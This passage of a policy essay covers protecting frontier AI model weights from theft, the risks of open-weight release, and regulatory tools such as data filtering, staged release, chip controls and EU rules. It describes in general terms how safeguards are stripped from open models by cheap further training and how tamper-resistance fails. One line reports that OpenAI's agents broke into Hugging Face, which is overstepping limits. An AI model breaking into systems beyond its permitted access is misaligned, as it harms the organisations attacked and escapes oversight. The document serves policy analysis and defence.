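One objection is that weights do nothing until someone runs them, and a data centre is a fixed installation. Belfield makes a version of this argument for regulating frontier AI through its hardware. Training a frontier model requires huge, expensive and visible infrastructure, and he estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could use five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Many steps in the AI supply chain also have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

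This is a good reason to inspect large data centres, but it applies much more to training a model than to running a stolen one. If an AI chip has 140 gigabytes of memory, a single server with eight of them can hold the whole terabyte, with a little memory left to run the model. One server couldn't support a popular chatbot, but a criminal group looking for weaknesses in a bank's software wouldn't need that much capacity.

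The hardware also gets cheaper, by about 30% a year according to a figure Gomes cites. If that continued, hardware to run the same stolen file would cost about a sixth as much after five years. He also notes that people can already run compressed versions of smaller models on consumer computers, where cloud companies can't monitor them. Those aren't frontier models, but their use shows how easily a model can run outside any regulated building.

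Even in a large data centre, an inspector might not recognise a stolen model. One check that Belfield describes would show whether a chip was in use but not what it was computing. That could expose an undeclared training run on thousands of chips, but a stolen model on rented servers would look like ordinary commercial use. If the servers were in a country that wanted the model, the inspector might not get in.

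The data-centre argument works best for the developer's own copies. Thiergart and colleagues confine each enclave to one building to make weights more like a fixed installation. A regulator could inspect that building, test its cap on outgoing data and order changes, much as it would at a plant. These powers protect the public only while the weights stay inside.

### A store of nuclear material is a closer comparison

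Nuclear material is portable too, so a power plant may be the wrong nuclear facility to compare with a weight file. A note in the IAEA's 2010 report distinguishes power plants from facilities that store material usable in weapons. At a power plant, the main security concern is sabotage that could cause a large release of radioactive material. Theft isn't a major concern unless the plant uses fresh mixed oxide fuel, which contains plutonium. At a storage facility, security may reasonably focus on theft, and sabotage may come second.

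A weight file is more like that store. The main danger is that someone will take the contents and use them elsewhere, and a regulator who thinks only of power plants may focus too much on damage at the site. The comparison also supports a joint requirement, because the IAEA says that safety and security need to be coordinated at every type of nuclear facility, whichever threat takes priority. But an AI developer may not be able to treat sabotage as a secondary threat. If hospitals depend on a model, deleting or corrupting its weights could harm patients, just as stealing them could harm other people.

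Taking inventory can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but not that model weights have been copied. If a store's records list 100 containers of plutonium and a count finds 99, the staff know that one is missing. If the police recover it unopened, the records balance again. A developer with three authorised copies of its weights will still count three after a theft. The thief can also make a thousand more copies of the weights, which is impossible with plutonium.

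Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to detect whether a state has diverted material to weapons. The IAEA notes that these may also help detect theft, though they don't necessarily prevent it. Access logs and traffic monitors could do a similar job for model weights. Inspectors who find a broken seal can weigh the material to learn whether any is gone, but a developer that finds a suspicious gap in its logs can't tell from the weights whether anyone copied them.

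### Rivals may reach the same capability anyway

Another objection is that protecting weights achieves little if competitors will soon have equally capable models. A competitor can learn from a model without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026, three American agencies warned that six China-based companies had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A limit on outgoing data may not prevent this if it lets ordinary answers through.

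Competitors can also learn how a developer built its model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a person can reveal some of it in a brief conversation. A developer can't keep all of it in one guarded enclave.

These routes still don't give a competitor everything theft would. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, from July 2026, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 lagged behind the leading American models, although it suggested that China might be catching up. Nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. A company in that position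 could use stolen weights to skip the training run, so theft may most benefit the competitors who would otherwise take longest to catch up.

A competitor that catches up may still keep its model behind filters, while a criminal with a stolen copy has no such filters. The objection does hold once someone publishes equally capable weights, because securing another copy then achieves little.

Until that happens, the objection affects how long protection has to last. If competitors were likely to publish an equal model in nine months, a developer could set its cap for the one-terabyte model at about 340 kilobits a second instead of 127, so that copying the file would take nine months instead of two years. But the developer would have to guess the publication date, and guessing too early would leave the weights exposed while they were still valuable to a thief.

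### Which plant rules carry over

Graded protection, or stronger protection for greater hazards, suits weights well, and RAND's levels already provide a scale. The main difficulty is deciding which models belong at which level, since the version most dangerous to lose may be one the developer never plans to release. Attack Surface AI therefore proposes that developers list all the models they use internally and give stronger protection to any that pose more risk than their leading public model. A helpful-only version used in a small research project could then need a higher level than the public version, which still has its refusals.

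The design basis threat also applies to AI, where it can be just as specific. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. That is about a thousand times the budget of the standard outside attacker in the EU's Code of Practice. A developer that chose which attacker to defend against could meet its target by choosing a weak one, so a regulator should set at least the minimum threat.

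Change control, the duty to assess a change before making it, may matter even more for weights than for a plant, because finding a mistake after the weights are stolen doesn't help much. Security measures need the same assessment. RAND's SL5 measures include keys that nobody can recover by another route, which keeps a thief from exploiting the recovery system. But if the developer of a hospital's model lost such a key, it could also lose the model. SL5 also puts security ahead of availability, for example by forbidding staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault. Those may be good rules for an experimental model that automates AI research, but a developer shouldn't apply them to a hospital service without first arranging a backup.

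Stock-taking can detect theft from a fixed installation, but it can't detect the copying of model weights. A developer still needs a list of its authorised copies, because it can't protect a copy it has forgotten. To detect unauthorised copying, it has to monitor what leaves the enclave, including drives and network traffic.

A developer also can't recall stolen weights, which changes what an emergency plan can do. The IAEA describes four layers of protection at a nuclear plant: prevention, early detection, mitigation and emergency planning. Plant staff can often limit an accident at its source, for instance by cooling the reactor. After weights are stolen, the developer can't reach the source, so it has to help the people the thief might attack. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer could use its own copy to find the same flaws and warn the affected companies. It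 should arrange this before any theft, since a thief could start using the model within hours.

Of the rules for nuclear plants, closure is the least suited to AI models. When a regulator shuts down an unsafe reactor, the fuel remains dangerous but stays in a known place. Closing an AI developer's service after its model weights were stolen would cut off hospitals that rely on the model without taking the weights from the thief. Closure could still be justified if the thief could get back in and other models were at risk. Otherwise, the regulator would do better to keep the service running and forbid the developer to store more capable weights on the same network until it had found and closed the route the thief used.

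## What can be required once weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer has a duty to keep them secret. It also cannot recall the copies or monitor their use, so a safety requirement for an open-weight model has to take effect before release or bind someone else, such as the website that distributes the weights or the hospital that runs them.

One security duty still applies after weights are public, which is to help users check that their copies are genuine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open models often pass through many hands, which gives more people a chance to insert hidden behaviour. A hospital, for example, needs to know that nobody has altered its copy to misread certain scans. A rule could require developers to publish a digital signature with the weights,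 so that anyone can check a copy against the original. This helps people who want the genuine model, but it doesn't stop anyone from deliberately altering one.

Publishing weights affects both safety and security, so a joint requirement should also cover it. The developer can do little afterwards to compensate for a mistake, so publication needs a stricter assessment than a reversible change does.

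### Tests with the safeguards removed

People can remove the safeguards from current open models cheaply and within minutes, so testing a model as released shows little about what a determined user could do with it. A rule can therefore require the developer to have a skilled team remove the safeguards, train the model further for dangerous tasks, and measure what it can do.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do. It also recommends setting the danger threshold lower than for a closed model, whose developer can still monitor users and block them. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models.

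Under this proposal, the developer would compare the result with what people can already obtain. If an equally capable model is already public, another one adds little risk. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but small increases add up. A rule that let each new model be 5% more dangerous than the last would allow a 63% increase after ten releases, so there also needs to be a fixed upper limit on risk.

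OpenAI ran a test of this kind for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Its researchers trained versions for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with other models. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also found little public evidence that leading open-weight developers evaluate safety rigorously. These tests are therefore feasible but rare, and the best example is a company's test of its own model.

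The result also depends on how hard the testers try. *TamperBench* (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, because earlier studies had used attacks and measures too different to compare. A developer free to choose the attack could pass by choosing a weak one, so a regulator would need to specify the attacks and keep the list up to date. Even a thorough test covers only the methods known at the time, while the weights may stay in use for years.

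Testing has a security cost too, because the developer has to guard the altered version, like any helpful-only model, until it deletes it.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and a later user has no suppressed knowledge to restore. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The models then resisted thousands of steps of hostile further training, each step being one small adjustment of the weights.

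Tamper-resistant training, which is meant to build lasting safeguards into a model that has already learned the material, has done worse. When other researchers attacked defences of this kind, the best lasted only several hundred training steps, although designers often report that their models withstood thousands of hostile training examples. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

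Even thousands of training steps may be a low barrier to an attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack could take minutes and cost tens of dollars, although the attacker also needs suitable training data, which may be harder to get. Tse and colleagues add that a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered model for everyone else. If better defences raised the cost of removal to $100,000 and 10,000 people used the altered model, the cost would be $10 per person.

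Filtering also has limits. OpenAI's researchers found it ineffective on gpt-oss, so the details of the method probably matter. Filtering has worked most clearly for removing whole scientific fields, and it works less well for narrow topics or general traits such as rudeness. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model without knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Such a model might still do worse than a knowledgeable one if it had to find the paper itself, just as human beginners do worse than experts when searching for answers to specialist questions. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

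Filtering can also make a model less useful, and sometimes less safe. O'Brien and colleagues' filter discarded many harmless documents. A medical model trained on no text about dangerous pathogens might fail to recognise an infection. The problem is worse for cyber skills, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider the value of filtering there an open question.

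Several Chinese developers are trying to limit those skills anyway. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have weaker offensive abilities and stronger defensive ones. This is promising if it lasts, but users can train an open model further, so regulators should ask for tests both before and after such training.

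At present, a rule could reasonably require filtering for the most dangerous areas of biology, but not treat it as proof of safety. The rule should also require developers to disclose how much they filtered and how. Casper and colleagues found that without this kind of information, it is hard to tell why filtering worked for one model and failed for another.

### Staged release

A developer can open access gradually, for example first to vetted testers, then to paying customers through its own servers, and finally to everyone as a download. Until the last step, it can still add safeguards or stop. Tse and colleagues would allow immediate open release only if the risk stayed broadly acceptable after tampering. They would stage or restrict the release of riskier models and suspend the release of any that crossed a red line, such as a specified level of help with biological weapons.

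Z.AI followed this sequence with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Security partners evaluated the model first, and Z.AI warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights. Defenders would not have had this chance to make repairs if Z.AI had released the weights immediately.

But a warning can cover only the weaknesses that someone has found by then. In October, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Attackers could use every later Firefox fix in the same way. A staged release therefore works best alongside a lasting change, such as delivering fixes to users faster.

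Engineers are also working on ways to share part of a model. A developer could keep some layers on its own servers, but users might reconstruct them, and sending data back and forth slows the model's answers. Encryption could let people run a model without reading its weights, but Casper and colleagues say current systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters. A trillion-parameter model is more than 10,000 times that size.

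### Duties on hosts, modifiers and deployers

Most people get open models from a few websites, so a rule could require those hosts to check who uploads a model, display its test results and remove versions built for harm. Hugging Face, the largest such site that Gomes discusses, held more than two million public models by 2025. Casper and colleagues report that hosts struggle to find models that break their rules. The original model's licence restrictions also tend to disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

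Researchers have developed tools that infer a model's ancestry from the weights. A host could use these to identify the descendants of a dangerous model and check them first. Removing a file from a popular site makes it harder for casual users to find, but people who already have it can share it in other ways.

Duties on the organisations that run open models are more promising, at least for preventing accidents. A hospital, for example, has an address, staff and a reason to obey the law, so a regulator can require it to filter inputs and outputs, keep logs, and control who can alter its copy of the model. The hospital also needs to retest the model after every modification, because further training can unintentionally weaken safeguards even when the data is harmless. The developer can't push a correction to other people's computers, so someone at the hospital has to be responsible for checking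 for updates and installing them.

Deployers' duties can replace many of the safety protections that the developer loses at release, but they do little to replace its protection against misuse, because they don't reach a criminal who runs the model privately.

### Open and modified models under EU law

The EU does not exempt the most capable open models. According to Tse and colleagues' account of the Code of Practice, providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them adversarially, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Cybersecurity can keep the weights secret only until they are published, but the other duties remain useful afterwards.

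Providers of smaller models have lighter duties. Gomes notes that the AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 training operations for systemic risk, and that the Commission's guidelines use 10^23 as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Many models that people can run on their own computers fall below 10^25.

Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Gomes sees a blind spot here, because removing safeguards takes very little computing. A rough calculation supports him. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so training a trillion-parameter model on a million tokens takes:

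6 × 10¹² × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is less than a millionth of 10^25. The gap may be narrower in law than Gomes suggests, because Tse and colleagues describe the test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the safeguards from a dangerous model could well change its systemic risk. An explicit rule would be clearer, covering any deliberate removal of safeguards from a model with systemic risk, however little computing it takes.

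Enforcement would still depend on finding the person responsible. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, companies can be liable without proof of fault if they sell defective software or substantially modify it. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it offers little against a volunteer who uploads an altered model under a false name.

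### Controls in chips and data centres

Weights need hardware to run, and hardware is harder to copy. Gomes proposes building checks into AI chips. One design, FlexHEG, puts a chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks whether the chip's use follows agreed rules. For example, it could confirm, without revealing the model or its data, that a training run stayed below a limit.

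Gomes suggests starting with three rules. Chips would produce a signed record of any training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only as approved copies that nobody could duplicate. And chips would report regularly to a licensing body, which could restrict any chip that missed one.

The evidence for these controls comes mostly from designs and prototypes. Existing processors have sealed areas that can run a small model securely. But most of these areas are on ordinary processors, and in one set of tests with DeepSeek models, a graphics chip was on average 12 times faster. Work to extend the same protection to graphics chips, which large models need, is unfinished. Older chips without the controls would also stay in use for years.

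The proposed rules also fit open-weight models badly. A record of large training runs would leave out the small runs that remove safeguards, which Gomes himself identifies as the main danger. He also suggests limiting the computing that a chip can do without a record, but a limit low enough to stop these small runs would also stop much ordinary work. If a model can run only as an approved copy, it is no longer open-weight in the usual sense, because its users can't run it wherever they like.

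Chip controls would be better at detecting someone who trains a new frontier model or runs thousands of copies of an existing one. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within about a year, so a rule that covers only data centres would miss anyone willing to wait that long.

A government that can switch off chips to stop a dangerous model could also switch off chips belonging to a critic or competitor. Gomes would require several parties to approve any shutdown, would keep public records for independent audit, and would make the rules expire unless governments renewed them. These conditions are sensible, but they make a global system harder to agree on.

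### How far open models lag behind closed ones

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index of general capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that leading open models were four to seven months behind in cyber tests, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks, and one from nearly seven months earlier in simulated attacks on whole networks.

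It is not certain that the cyber gap is still shrinking. AISI reported on only two open models in 2026 and made no special effort to improve their scores. In October, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

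AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. If defenders repaired 20% of their remaining weaknesses each month (a made-up rate for illustration), 41% would remain after four months and 21% after seven. Shortening the lag from seven months to four would therefore almost double the number of weaknesses still open when an equally capable model became public.

The security commitment in the EU's Code no longer covers a closed model once an open-weight model has surpassed it. Because open-weight models lag closed ones by an average of four months, a closed model could lose that protection soon after its release. If the developer judged capability by a general index, this might happen while the closed model was still better at cyberattacks. The comparison should therefore cover each dangerous ability separately.

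### Restrict, release, or move control to hardware

People who favour restriction want developers to withhold the weights of models above some level of dangerous capability. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, though that doesn't show whether the hackers would have failed without the model.

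China's proposed export controls would cover core technologies of models that meet specified thresholds, including 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Foreigners could still use some of the models through online services. Size and ranking are easy to check, but they are poor measures of danger because a small model trained specially for cyberattacks could fall below every threshold.

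In the United States, a licensing law would raise the constitutional question of whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

The short lag weakens the case for restricting one company or country alone, because another developer may publish an equal model within months. But the lag depends on what Chinese companies choose to publish, and Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its latest flagship. If the leading developers in both countries held back their most dangerous models, the lag would probably grow, and defenders would have more time to prepare.

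Supporters of release argue that openness lets outsiders check a developer's claims, study a model's inner workings and adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. They also argue that it spreads power beyond a few companies and governments. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. His company benefits commercially from open models, but one of them, GLM-5.2, clearly helped it defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

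To supporters of open release, the lag between open and closed models suggests that an open model adds little to what people can already do with closed services. But closed services have filters and monitoring, while AISI found that safeguards did little to hinder its cyber tests of recent open models. The lag better supports releasing models some months behind the frontier, after defenders have used the stronger closed ones. That works only if defenders, including the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software, have access to those closed models.

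Some proposals combine release with limits. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American developers publish capable models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, competition law would let them cooperate on security. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both companies oppose blanket bans, a position that still leaves room for withholding particular models.

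Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push use out of sight, as people turn to smuggled chips, informal copies and providers in countries with weaker rules. He argues that poorer countries also become more dependent on foreign companies. He accepts that limits can reduce some risks, particularly from extreme capabilities, but thinks this displacement may cancel the benefit. He therefore argues that control should move to hardware, under international oversight.

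His evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not how much risk the evasion adds. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. Neither figure measures what happens when a developer withholds a model's weights. A restriction that led some people to use a model secretly could still reduce harm if it kept many more people from using it at all.

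The lag supports Gomes's view that one country can't contain a capability alone for long. But it also counts against his remedy, controlled chips, because open models catch up in months and replacing the world's AI chips would take years. Until controlled chips are common, a government worried about the next dangerous open model has to act before the developer publishes the weights.
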